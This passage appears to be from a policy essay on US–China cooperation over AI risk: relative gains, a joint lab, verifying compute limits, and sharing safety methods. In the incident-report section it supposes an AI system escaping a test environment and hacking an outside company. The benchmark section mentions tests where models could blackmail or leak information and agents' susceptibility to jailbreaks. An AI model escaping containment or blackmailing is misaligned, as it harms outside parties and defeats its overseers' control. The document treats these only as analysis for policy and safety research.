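
The analysis so far assumes that each country cares only about its own payoff. The political scientist Joseph Grieco argued in 1988 that states also worry about relative gains, because a partner that gains more today may be a stronger enemy tomorrow. In his formula, a state values a deal at its own gain minus k times the amount by which its partner's gain exceeds its own, where k measures how much the state minds the gap. Suppose a deal on AI gives the United States a gain of 10 and China a gain of 14. The United States would value the deal at 10 − 4k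 and would reject it if k were above 2.5, even though both countries would gain.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) applies a similar idea to the AI race. It models a country's security as its own AI capability minus its rival's, with the rival's multiplied by a "rivalry coefficient", ψ. A country that pauses for safety while its rival continues therefore becomes less secure, even though its own systems are no worse than before.

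Adding this coefficient to the worked example makes restraint much harder. Mutual restraint is now worth 50 − 50ψ to each country, because each subtracts ψ times the other's 50. Racing alone is still worth 100 × (1 − p), because the loser gets nothing that could be subtracted. Racing is now the better choice until p, the chance of disaster, reaches (1 + ψ)/2 instead of one half. If ψ is one half, that threshold is 75 per cent. If ψ is 1, racing is better unless disaster is certain, because a country that cares only about its lead loses nothing when a disaster destroys both sides equally.

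Snidal replied to Grieco in 1991 that relative gains matter most when there are only two states. When there are more, a state that refuses a good deal with one rival may fall behind others that accept similar deals. Robert Powell argued in the same year that concern about relative gains depends on whether one side could use its gains against the other in war. If using force would do a state more harm than good, its rival's larger gain is less threatening.

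Both arguments suggest that relative gains should matter a great deal for AI. The United States and China are far ahead of other countries, so neither has much reason to fear that a third will overtake it while they negotiate. Nuclear weapons make war between them extremely destructive, which by Powell's reasoning should make relative gains matter less. But a decisive lead in AI might let one side disable the other's forces, which would make war a usable option again. By contrast, a fall in smallpox cases in India or Brazil did not help either superpower defeat the other.

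*Intelligence Rising* is a role-playing game in which players act as governments and companies in an AI race. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) reports that strong safety efforts often failed near the end of the game because a country that was behind started a conflict to stop its rival from locking in its dominance. Players face no real harm from starting a war, so this is weak evidence about real governments, but it illustrates how an agreement that makes AI safer could still collapse over who is ahead.

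### Could a joint laboratory equalise the gains?

One response is to make sure neither country can win. *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) proposes merging a leading American developer with a leading Chinese one, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, into a laboratory called "OpenSeek". Both governments would put their AI investments into it so that it stayed ahead of every competitor. It would train one base model and adapt it into an American and a Chinese version. The two countries would also split the compute for running the models roughly equally, since a model is of little use without the chips to run it.

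Goldstein and Salib prefer sharing AI models to disarmament because a country that gives up frontier AI also loses medicines, scientific discoveries and economic growth. A government that builds fewer missiles, by contrast, can spend the money on housing or schools. Because software can be copied at almost no cost, the leader can let its rival catch up by sharing a model while keeping its own copy.

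In the worked example, sharing the prize lowers the payoff that makes cheating attractive. A country that raced alone but had to split the 100 with its rival would get 50 × (1 − p), which is less than 50 whenever there is any risk of disaster. Tan also recommends sharing, because it gives each side less reason to deploy first.

But the laboratory would require a great deal of trust from the start. Goldstein and Salib reject a simple promise to share models because either country could secretly keep a better one for itself. A joint laboratory faces the same problem, since either country could secretly run a better laboratory. They answer that the joint laboratory would have the best researchers and the most compute, but each government would still have to believe that its rival had committed them.

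Equal shares would also favour whichever country is behind, so Washington would have to give up both its companies' lead and its advantage in chips. Bucknall and colleagues write that a leading state may avoid even joint safety research because it could help a rival catch up. They add that a partner might plant hidden weaknesses in shared infrastructure. Equal access to a model would not ensure equal gains, because one country might be better at using it militarily.

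A joint laboratory would remove some of the pressure to cut corners, but it would still be building the most powerful AI in the world. Whether its models were safe would depend on how the two governments used the time they gained.

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) examines a more modest bargain, in which the leader shares some of its technical discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue one dangerous kind of technology. Some bargains of this kind are self-enforcing, because each side does better by keeping them. The two countries' laboratories would stay separate, but when the rewards of being first are high, the bargain works only for some gaps in capability. The leader would also have to choose discoveries that wouldn't simply help the laggard break the deal later.

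### Where each AI danger belongs

Among AI risks, misuse by terrorists and criminals is the closest to an outside threat, since neither government gains much if the other fails to prevent an attack. Bucknall and colleagues cite US–China agreements to combat money laundering through cryptocurrency as an example of rivals cooperating against this kind of threat. Misuse also partly shares smallpox's weakest-link problem, since criminals anywhere can use a dangerous model that a developer in one country releases without safeguards. But it is not a purely outside threat, because preventing it may require a country to restrict models that its own companies want to publish.

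The AI race is a problem of mutual restraint. Each country wants the lead, and if one slows down, the other may take it. Accidental military escalation is partly a shared outside threat and partly a problem of restraint. Neither side wants an accidental war, so both would gain from a way to explain a malfunction quickly. But limits on autonomous weapons would require each to give up something it values.

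Loss of control over AI is harder to classify as either an outside threat or a matter of self-restraint. Goldstein and Salib compare powerful AI that is hard to control to invading aliens. They recall that Ronald Reagan, on a walk with Mikhail Gorbachev during their 1985 Geneva summit, asked whether the two countries would put aside their differences if aliens invaded the Earth, and Gorbachev agreed that they would.

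There is a good case for treating loss of control as an external hazard of this sort. A government that wants powerful AI wants AI that obeys it. A system that escaped its developer's control would not necessarily favour the country that built it. Roussel and colleagues therefore treat the damage as a public cost that falls on both the developer and its rival. The United States would benefit if Chinese developers kept better control of their models, much as the Soviet Union benefited when its neighbours vaccinated their people. On this view, each side should be willing to share its control methods and warn the other about failures.

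The case for mutual restraint starts from the fact that Reagan's aliens were an outside threat, whereas an AI system that escapes control would come from a laboratory that one of the two countries had supported because it wanted the technology. Testing for longer or delaying the most capable systems may be the surest way to reduce the danger, but a country that does this alone could lose its lead. Roussel and colleagues model this trade-off by treating safety as a tax on capability. Both governments might therefore race even though they fear losing control of AI, as in a prisoner's dilemma.

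AI risk is partly an outside threat and partly a problem of mutual restraint. If a method makes a model easier to control without slowing its development, a country can adopt it whatever its rival does, and has good reason to want its rival to adopt it too. But if control requires months of delay, each government has to consider what the other will do in that time.

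## Can the danger be limited without limiting a technology both sides want?

Governments accept restraint more readily when they can remove a danger and keep the technology it comes from. Separability is the degree to which this is possible. Smallpox was fully separable, and sulphur pollution was less so because a coal-fired power station produces sulphur dioxide along with electricity. But engineers can remove most of the sulphur by passing the exhaust through a limestone mixture, and the station still supplies nearly as much electricity, at a somewhat higher cost. The danger is harder to remove from AI models, because the abilities that make them dangerous are often the ones that make them useful.

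### A model that finds software flaws

A model that is good at finding flaws in software might find that a program copies incoming messages into memory without checking their length. An attacker who knows this may be able to crash the program or take control of it. The program's owner can use the same information to add the missing check. If the developer trained the model to overlook such flaws, it would be no use to either the attacker or the owner.

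Older security tools have the same double use. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) give the example of Nmap, an open-source program that attackers and defenders both use to look for weaknesses in networks. A bank's security team needs the latest attack tools so it can try them on the bank's systems before a criminal does.

A developer can still choose who gets the model, as Anthropic did in April 2026 when it kept Claude Mythos from the public. That helps against criminals, as long as nobody publishes the weights of an equally capable model. It helps much less between the two governments, because each has agencies that defend its own networks and break into foreign ones. If Washington promised to use such a model only for defence, Beijing would have no easy way to check.

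The superpowers agreed to reduce air pollution in 1979 despite the cost to industry, so a danger doesn't have to be completely separable from a useful technology for rivals to limit it. The remaining cost only has to be bearable. Filters lowered the cost of cutting sulphur, as substitutes did for the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. A technique that removed a dangerous ability from AI models and left the rest intact would do the same for AI. But sulphur was waste that power companies didn't want, whereas customers and armed forces both want AI that can find software flaws. Countries downwind could also measure sulphur in their own air, while a model in a foreign data centre gives off no comparable sign of what it can do.

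### Why some technologies are easier to limit than others

Most weapons are related to some civilian technology, yet governments have managed to limit only some of them. Vaynman and Volpe explain the difference with two properties of the technology, distinguishability and integration. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military uses from civilian ones. It depends on what the technology looks like, how people develop it, where they deploy it and how fast they could convert it between the two uses. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use it. When military and civilian uses look alike, inspectors need more access to detect cheating. That access also exposes secrets unrelated to the agreement if the technology is widely used.

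| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Military and civilian uses easy to tell apart | Long-range missiles since 1970: governments agreed limits and checked them from a distance | Warships and aircraft: governments agreed some limits, using their own intelligence or restricted inspections |
| Military and civilian uses hard to tell apart | Nuclear material: governments accepted intensive inspections | Cyber weapons, and space technology since 1970: governments failed to agree limits |

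Long-range missiles became easier to limit as they grew more distinct from space rockets. When the superpowers discussed a freeze on the missiles in 1964, the Soviet military and space programmes were using the same rockets and launch sites. The Americans therefore wanted to inspect both programmes, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s, the military missiles stood in hardened silos, while space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known sites. American analysts could now tell them apart, and the United States stopped demanding inspections. Coe and Vaynman attribute more of the change to better spy satellites. On either account, SALT I became possible once each side could check the limits without entering the other's territory.

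Biotechnology became harder to limit after scientists learned to modify genes in the 1970s and the technology spread through medicine and industry. Research on defences against a disease also looks much like research on using it as a weapon. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned the weapons but did not require inspections, which the Soviet Union would not have accepted. The Soviet Union then violated the convention in ways that other countries struggled to detect. Later attempts to add inspections failed, partly because biotechnology companies wanted to protect their research.

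The chemical industry is also widespread, yet its companies came to accept intrusive inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Vaynman and Volpe explain that governments already regulated the industry heavily, and that its technology was mature, so competitors had few secrets to steal. Leading AI developers are closer to the biotechnology companies, since much of their value lies in recent research that their rivals don't have.

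The dataset behind these comparisons covers 24 weapon technologies since the Industrial Revolution, which Vaynman and Volpe divide into 29 cases because some changed over time. In two cases, military and civilian uses were easy to tell apart and the technology had few uses. Both led to agreements. In five cases, military and civilian uses were hard to tell apart and the technology was widely used: cyber weapons, drones since 2006, motor vehicles, biotechnology since 1953 and space technology since 1970. Of these, only biotechnology led to an arms control agreement. In space, a craft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. During talks on banning anti-satellite weapons in the late 1970s, Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked for the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle.

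Vaynman and Volpe expect controls on military AI to fail for the same reasons. Their data can't show whether they are right, because the data cover only five cases, none of them AI. They also left out semiconductors and high-performance computers, which are not weapons in themselves and which governments had shown little interest in limiting. They did quickly code both as hard to distinguish and highly integrated.

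### What inspectors learn besides compliance

Coe and Vaynman blame the rarity of arms control on a conflict between transparency and security, which they model formally. In their model, an agreement needs inspections that are thorough enough to deter cheating but reveal too little to tempt the inspecting state to attack or build up its own forces.

Suppose that deterring a cheat takes a 60 per cent chance of catching a violation, but any inspection with more than a 40 per cent chance would also expose the inspected country's defences. The two states then cannot reach an agreement, even if both would have kept it. The model implies that they could always reach one if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, however tempting it was to cheat.

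The argument draws partly on the case of Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, especially at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the security office that both hid the programmes and protected him. He feared that the United States would use what the inspectors saw to overthrow him, and the CIA had in fact penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq was still hiding weapons.

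The superpowers got around the problem in their negotiations over intermediate-range missiles in the 1980s. The United States first proposed inspections at any time and place, then realised it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its own factories on those terms. It later proposed access to a single missile factory, with a sensor that would show whether a missile leaving the factory was a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. The two governments signed the treaty in 1987.

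Governments can sometimes avoid intrusive inspections by banning the civilian technology as well. Coe and Vaynman note that the great powers between the world wars could have made limits on mechanised forces easier to check by banning the manufacture of all motor vehicles. Inspectors would no longer have had to tell army lorries from civilian ones, but the ban would also have deprived civilians of new vehicles.

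### An agreement to declare large training runs

Daley (2026) applies these ideas to AI in *Proving the Negative* by imagining an agreement between the United States and China. Each country would have to declare in advance any training run that used more than a set amount of computing on the covered chips, and let monitors follow it. Both could keep developing AI and would give up only the chance to surprise each other, which makes this easier to agree to than a cap on capability. Daley concedes that the agreement would not suit a country that expected a lead in AI to bring lasting dominance, because warning its rival would weaken its advantage.

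To confirm that a run stayed below the threshold, monitors might ask how many chips a site has, how they are connected, how heavily the operator uses them, what data passes through the network and what the training program does. In the process, they could also learn how quickly the country can mobilise its computing power, where the bottlenecks are, which sites do national security work and how a leading company organises its most valuable process. Even summary reports, collected over time, might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments. A government also has to consider what its rival could later work out from stored records with better AI tools.

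Daley takes his main historical example from early 1963, when the superpowers were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so a complete ban would have required some on-site inspections. Khrushchev offered three a year and Washington wanted seven. According to Daley, both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government should accept, not scientific findings. The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and the wording of the treaty. The treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests, which were the ones that required inspections.

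Opponents of a complete ban also pointed out that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. Nobody knew how well this would work or what other traces it would leave. Opponents assumed the worst and treated any remaining risk as a reason to reject the ban.

Daley expects fear of spying and demands for proof to reinforce each other in an AI agreement. A government that fears spying hands over less data, which makes its rival less certain that it is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the rival country use that uncertainty to demand stricter checks, which would reveal more and so increase the fear of spying. Better monitoring technology may not break the cycle, because software that can detect a forbidden training run can also extract secrets from the data.

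The test-ban talks are only one case, and the 1987 missile treaty suggests that negotiators can escape the cycle. The sensor at the missile factory showed whether the factory was complying and revealed little else. Daley calls this property filterability and wants designers to build it into AI monitoring, although he regards it as conjecture that they could do so against a determined state. He also recommends joint technical tests before governments settle their positions. An international group of scientists spent two decades testing ways to detect nuclear explosions, and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty later drew on their work, but AI is changing too quickly for governments to wait that long.

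### Would a limit on training compute last?

Large training runs look like one of the easier parts of AI to limit without limiting the rest. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) writes that a frontier model may need 10,000 or even 100,000 chips to train but can then run on just a few. A limit on the largest runs would therefore let people keep using existing models. Both countries would still give up the better models they could have trained, so the limit would restrict some of the technology they want.

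Any limit on training compute also becomes less effective as developers learn to train equally capable models with less computing. Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. After two years, a developer would need one-ninth as much at the low end and 1/3,600 as much at the high end. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit, which would bring smaller sites and more harmless work under inspection.

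Limits on chemical weapons don't become less effective in this way, because the quantity of precursors (ingredients) that a chemical weapon requires does not shrink several-fold every year. This difference weakens the analogy that *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) draws between controls on chips and the Chemical Weapons Convention's controls on precursors.

Developers can also improve a finished model's results by letting it compute for longer on each problem. *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that a model trained below a threshold of 10²⁵ operations can reach frontier-level ability this way. Governments might then have to monitor the use of AI as well as its training, and use is what both countries value most. Barnett notes that the problem may be smaller if dangerous abilities take a great deal of computing to use, because they might then be feasible only at large sites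 that inspectors already watch.

Barnett thinks governments would probably have to restrict some AI research too for a limit to last more than a few months. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) examines how they could check compliance. Inspectors would have an easier job because researchers need computing power to test their ideas and few people can advance the frontier. AI systems that do the research themselves would make inspection much harder. Barnett suggests tracking leading researchers and interviewing them regularly, but an interview could expose a company's secrets as easily as an inspection of its chips.

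### Can inspectors find and check the chips?

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for verifying AI agreements. It divides the work into monitoring the chips at known sites, tracking new chips from the factory and finding hidden ones. Tracking new chips is the easiest of the three, because one company, TSMC, makes almost all of the most advanced chips, and another, ASML, is the only maker of the machines that print their finest patterns.

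Hidden chips are the hardest part. Analysts have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, and could probably trace many of the rest. Satellites and other methods can find most sites with the computing power of 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which draw about 10 megawatts. Smaller sites are much harder to tell from ordinary buildings. If a country deliberately hid its chips, inspectors could not rule out a secret site with the power of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. That is roughly the number Barnett says a frontier model needs, so a single undetected site might defeat the agreement. However, the satellite figure comes from one study of public data, and intelligence agencies may do better.

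Inspectors have more to work with at declared sites, although each method covers only part of the problem:

- *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a way to record the data entering and leaving a group of chips, so that neither country has to trust a processor supplied by the other. It does not address undeclared chips.
- *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) offers a way to prove which model an operator ran, in milliseconds instead of minutes. It does not cover how the developer trained the model.
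- Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, found that power readings alone put only a weak limit on hidden computing, and that the limit tightens when inspectors have more access.

Giving inspectors more access renews the fear of spying, especially at military data centres. Barnett warns that governments may refuse to let inspectors into them, in which case even a government that was complying could not prove it. As a last resort, countries could switch their chips off and let inspectors confirm it. Like a ban on all motor vehicles, that would be easy to check but would remove the technology's benefits along with its danger.

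Some of these methods may first be tried in enforcing export controls. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) discusses estimating a chip's location from how long it takes to answer a trusted server, and suggests that such checks could later support international agreements. China may be reluctant to adopt methods that the United States first used to enforce chip controls against it.

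Monitoring also has to be quick enough for a country to respond. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in which both countries stop advancing their AI but keep acquiring chips. In its example, the follower starts six months behind and would need 12 months to catch up if it secretly resumed work at once. After two years, its extra chips would cut that to 5.7 months. As the leader's time to react shrinks, deterring a secret advance takes more monitoring. After 18.9 months, the monitoring costs more than the pause is worth to at least one country. Halving the cost of monitoring would keep the pause viable for 31.8 months, while doubling it would rule out a pause from the start.

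Gan presents these figures as a scenario, not a forecast. They include the resources that monitoring uses but not the secrets it exposes, so the conflict that Coe and Vaynman describe would probably make a pause harder to sustain. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed a five-year pause, far longer than any of these versions of the model would support.

### Biological weapons and nuclear command

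Governments could also try to limit a specific danger, such as AI help with biological weapons, rather than AI progress in general. A developer can leave the most sensitive material out of a model's training data or train the model to refuse certain requests. People who use the model to write letters or computer code would lose nothing, but scientists who study dangerous diseases might lose useful help because their work closely resembles weapons research. The safeguards may also be incomplete, since a capable model might work out some of the missing material from general biology, and users can retrain an open-weight model.

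Checking these safeguards would expose fewer secrets than monitoring a training run. American experts can test a published Chinese model on their own computers, and Chinese experts can test any American models they can access over the internet. Neither group can test models that a company or an army keeps private, but terrorists would have to steal such a model to use it.

AI in nuclear command can also be limited without giving up most of what people value in AI. If both countries promised that a person would always decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon, their civilian economies would lose nothing. The promise would be extremely difficult to verify, because an inspector would need access to some of the most secret systems in either country, and the operators could change the software after the visit. Both governments might keep the promise anyway, since neither wants a computer fault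 to start a nuclear war. But a government that feared a surprise attack might come to want an automatic response, in case its leaders had no time to decide.

Governments have sometimes avoided the need for inspections by banning an act that others can see. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical and biological weapons but let countries keep making them. Vaynman and Volpe cite it as a case in which a narrower agreement avoided the difficulty of detecting cheating. A country that broke the protocol did so on a battlefield, where its enemy would notice. But if a country secretly gave an AI system control of its nuclear weapons, others might not find out until the system launched one.

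## Can safety methods be shared without helping a rival build stronger AI?

When the United States told the Soviet Union how to put a coded lock on a nuclear weapon, it did not make Soviet weapons more powerful. AI safety research is harder to share because work that makes a model safer often makes it more useful too. Researchers call this side effect a capability externality. It gives the leading country a reason to keep even its safety research from a rival.

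### How training for safety makes a model more useful

The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A newly trained language model has only learned to predict the next word in a text. If a user asks it how to treat a burn, it may reply with more questions about burns, because many web pages contain lists of questions. Developers use RLHF to correct this in three steps:

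1. People read pairs of answers to the same request and choose the better one.
2. The developer trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict those choices. The reward model gives each answer a score, r. The usual formula for the chance that people prefer answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), so an answer that scores one point more than another should win 73 per cent of the time.
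3. The developer adjusts the original model until its answers score highly, while limiting how far its behaviour can drift from where it started.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the people comparing a model's answers usually mark down instructions for poisoning someone, code that doesn't run, and answers that miss the point. Training on these judgments therefore makes the model both safer and more useful, and the developer can't easily separate the two effects. In 2022 OpenAI found that people preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. A country that learned RLHF from its rival would have gained a much better product as well as a safer one.

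RLHF can also serve whatever values its user chooses. *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), from the American research organisation RAND, notes that a developer could use it to train a model to support freedom and equality or to support Chinese Communist Party ideology. The report also describes less direct ways for safety work to add capability. A test of whether a model can help with cyberattacks could become training material for a model that is good at them. Interpretability research, which looks inside a model to work out how it reaches its answers, has in a few cases inspired more efficient designs. Those designs help developers who are short of advanced chips, as Chinese developers are, but are no safer than the old ones.

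### Do safety tests measure safety or capability?

If every improvement in safety also made models more capable, a leading country could never share safety research without shrinking its lead. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examined benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models, to see whether models that do well on safety benchmarks are simply the more capable ones.

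They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks of general ability, including mathematics problems and medical questions. They combined these into a single capability score using principal component analysis, a technique that finds the weighted sum of scores on which the models differ most. This score captured about 71 per cent of the variation between the models. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 100 per cent means the rankings are identical, and −100 per cent means one is the reverse of the other.

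In the table, a higher score on a benchmark always means a safer model.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | The model recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | It gives the kind of answers people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | It treats groups equally in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
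| Human Jailbreaks | It resists prompts written to defeat its safeguards | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | It doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | It lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Ren and colleagues found that around half of the safety benchmarks they studied hardly measured anything separate from capability. The top three safety benchmarks were among them, judged against the average correlation of 67.5 per cent between benchmarks of general ability. The researchers warned that companies could use such benchmarks for "safetywashing", presenting a more capable model as a safer one.

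More capable models tend to score better on certain safety benchmarks. This correlation doesn't prove that safety research makes models more capable, but it gives some idea of which research does. A team can raise a model's MT-Bench score by improving the model in general. Making a model resist jailbreaks requires something else, since the more capable models in the study were, if anything, easier to jailbreak. Rivals would probably risk less by sharing work on jailbreak resistance than work on raising MT-Bench scores.

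Those models are old by now, and they mostly answered questions. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, tested up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 on benchmarks for AI agents, models that use software tools to carry out tasks. In one benchmark, R-Judge, the model reads records of what an agent did and labels each one safe or unsafe. The headline score correlated at 0.76 with a test of general knowledge, but when Wang and colleagues counted only how often a model labelled harmless records safe, the correlation fell to 0.16. The headline score was also a poor measure of safety, because a program that labelled every record unsafe would have scored 0.690, higher than five of the 21 models with usable results.

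More knowledgeable models did worse on another of their tests, in which a model in a fictional scenario could blackmail someone or leak information. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reports preliminary signs that more capable models are also easier to attack or more likely to misbehave unprompted in other tests. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) explains that a stronger model can rate as less safe partly because it is able to do more harm. GPT-5 might help someone design a weapon, which GPT-2, from 2019, could not do. More encouragingly, *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) concludes that training aimed at safety reduced agents' vulnerability far more than general improvements would predict.

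Some safety work therefore adds little capability, so a leader can share it at less risk, but the rival may not use it. Developers will readily adopt a safety method that also improves their models, but those are the methods a leader most wants to keep. A method that does not improve performance, or that slows the model down, is safer to share, but a competitor in a hurry is more likely to ignore it. The nuclear locks did not have this problem because both governments wanted firm control of their own weapons, whatever the other did.

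### Why a simple lock was easier to share than a complex one

A permissive action link is a lock that prevents a nuclear weapon from being armed until someone enters the right code. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered these locks for American weapons stationed with NATO allies. His officials wanted the Soviet Union to have them too, since a rogue Soviet officer could start a war that neither government wanted. That December John McNaughton, the Pentagon's top lawyer, described the idea in a public speech, partly so that the Soviet government would hear about it.

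The political scientist Jeffrey Ding's 2024 study *Keep your enemies safer* compares this case with three later ones in which the United States considered helping another country with nuclear safety and security.

| Country | Period | What was at issue | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 1961–1963 | The basic idea of a coded lock | The United States shared it |
| China | 1990–1999 | More advanced locks | The United States did not share them |
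| Pakistan | 1998–2003 | More advanced locks | The United States did not share them |
| Russia | 1994–2007 | Complex systems for protecting warheads and nuclear material | The two countries' experts worked together for years |

The early locks were simple electromechanical devices. Once Soviet engineers knew the idea, they could design a lock for their own weapons, so the Americans didn't have to reveal how American warheads worked. Bucknall and colleagues also credit the locks' simplicity for the exchange's success.

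Later locks were much more complicated. Engineers built them deep into the warhead so that a thief with tools and plenty of time could not bypass them, and some could disable the weapon after too many wrong codes. An engineer helping another country fit such a lock needs to know a lot about that country's weapon and may reveal details of American ones. The work also depends on tacit knowledge, which people learn by working together and cannot fully write down. Because a speech cannot convey this knowledge, experts have to meet repeatedly, and each government has to trust that the other's experts have not come to spy.

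American and Russian weapons scientists were already visiting each other's laboratories when their governments signed a 1994 agreement to exchange technical information on warhead safety. Chinese and American scientists had much less contact, and an exchange between their nuclear laboratories collapsed at the end of the 1990s amid accusations of espionage. Pakistani officials worried that an American lock on their nuclear weapons might contain a hidden switch that would let Washington disable them. RAND concludes that the lack of earlier contact held back cooperation with China and Pakistan, even though other circumstances tended to favour it.

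Four cases cannot show how much of the difference was due to trust, because the countries also differed in other ways. Russia in the 1990s was short of money, and Washington feared that thieves would steal its nuclear material. China was a rising power, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty complicated any help with Pakistan's weapons. But unlike these differences, Ding's account of complexity explains how the superpowers managed to share a safety technology at the height of the Cold War, when they trusted each other very little.

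AI safety methods also vary in how much time and access it takes to share them. A government can explain in one sentence that a person should approve every nuclear launch. Teaching a rival's engineers to monitor a frontier model during training, and to recognise a false alarm, would take much longer and require more access on both sides.

### Better brakes and faster driving

According to RAND, American officials also feared that giving Pakistan the locks would raise the overall risk, because Pakistan would hold its weapons at a higher state of readiness once it had firmer control over launches.

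RAND applies the same reasoning to AI, comparing safety methods to "seatbelts and brakes" that let a driver go faster. An army is more likely to rely on an AI system that its engineers have made easier to control. Shared methods might therefore make China a stronger military competitor. China might also deploy systems only slightly safer than before, and one of them could malfunction in a crisis.

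Suppose a shared control method halves the chance that a military AI system fails on any one mission. If commanders respond by using the system on three times as many missions, the expected number of failures rises by 50%.

If commanders have kept AI out of dangerous missions because they don't trust it, a better control method could lead them to use it much more. If fear of falling behind has already pushed them into using unreliable systems, safer ones will mostly reduce accidents. The objection to sharing safety methods is therefore weakest in an intense arms race, where both armies would deploy the technology anyway. It is stronger for uses that both armies still avoid, such as nuclear command.

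### Four risks of working with a rival

Bucknall and colleagues identify four risks of technical cooperation. Joint work could advance AI capabilities everywhere, including dangerous ones. It could help the rival more than it helps the country sharing its knowledge. It could expose other national secrets, such as details of the computer networks that a cyberattack would target. And it could let a hostile partner do damage, for instance by planting a backdoor (a hidden way in) in a system that both countries use.

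They assess four areas of research for these risks. Infrastructure here means shared computing power and software for safety research, and evaluations test what a model can do and how it behaves.

| Area | Advances AI everywhere | Helps the rival more | Exposes secrets | Lets a partner do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification methods | Unlikely, for example when proving how much compute a developer used | Low if both sides already know the facts they are checking | Possible, since the work may reveal chip designs or data-centre security | A partner could plant a backdoor that lets it fake compliance |
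| Protocols and standards | Low, because they write down existing knowledge | Minimal when both sides share that knowledge | Avoidable if negotiators keep to less sensitive topics | Little direct risk, but a country may bend a standard to its own advantage |
| Infrastructure | Possible, because the same tools can serve ordinary AI research | Possible, though a partner can see more of what happens on a shared system | Varies, since some projects build on sensitive national systems | A partner could misuse computing power or plant a backdoor |
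| Evaluations | Unlikely directly, though developers may chase a high score | Possible, if testers share ways of drawing out a model's best performance | High for cyberattacks, low for biased or false content | Low for a shared set of questions, higher if testers get access to models |

Bucknall and colleagues judge verification and protocols to be easier areas for cooperation than infrastructure and evaluations, but they don't advise governments to avoid the harder two. Their judgement on protocols is easy to accept, since two countries can agree on what counts as an incident without teaching each other how to build anything. Their judgement on verification is less clear, because inspectors who monitor a limit on AI can learn secrets, and the table shows that even designing the monitoring equipment carries some of that risk. They suggest developing the equipment in the open and paying outsiders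 to find flaws, so that a backdoor would be harder to hide.

The four areas are also very broad. Cooperation on evaluations, for example, could mean sharing a testing team's best prompts, which could quickly improve a rival's models. Even a phrase as simple as "think step by step" once made language models much better at many tasks. But it could also mean sharing a statistical method for spotting unreliable test results, which would give the rival almost no help in building stronger AI.

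### RAND's case for less technical subjects

RAND thinks it would be safer for Washington to discuss how to manage AI than to cooperate on technical work. It suggests topics such as risk management, incident reporting and "red lines", the points at which a model's abilities or behaviour should cause greater concern. American and Chinese officials could also compare what they have learned from running safety institutes.

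On these subjects the United States may be able to learn as much from China as it can teach. RAND noted in January 2025 that all three of China's existing regulations on AI systems required some form of incident reporting, while American officials were still discussing how such a scheme might work. But RAND judged that the United States was clearly ahead in technical safety research, so it would give more than it received there.

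RAND cites the nuclear locks as a precedent, but its proposal is quite different from what the United States did in the 1960s. The Soviet Union learned of a device that could stop an unauthorised launch, whereas a Chinese official who learned how Americans classify AI incidents would have no comparable safeguard to install. RAND's topics are less risky to share partly because they do less to make Chinese models safer.

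Non-technical exchanges may still help build relationships, which is RAND's other argument for them. If Ding is right about tacit knowledge, American and Chinese experts will find it very hard to work together on a complicated safety method in an emergency unless they already know each other. Regular meetings about incident reports could let them get to know each other beforehand. RAND concedes, though, that some non-technical exchanges could encourage a country to use AI more boldly.

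### Three examples

#### A format for incident reports

A common incident report form might record when the incident happened, what kind of system was involved, how serious the damage was, whether it was continuing and whom to call. Agreeing on the form would not improve anyone's models. A government could try to define "incident" in a way that excused its own failures, but its rival would see this during the negotiations.

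Completed incident reports are more sensitive than the blank form. When an AI system breaks out of a test environment and hacks an outside company, the hacked company's government needs to know which networks are at risk, but not how the developer trained the system or exactly how it escaped. An agreement would have to settle which details to include, who receives them, and how large an incident must be before a government has to report it. Bucknall and colleagues expect any reporting standard to cover these points. Governments could practise exchanging reports on incidents that are already public before they share anything confidential.

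#### A method for detecting deception

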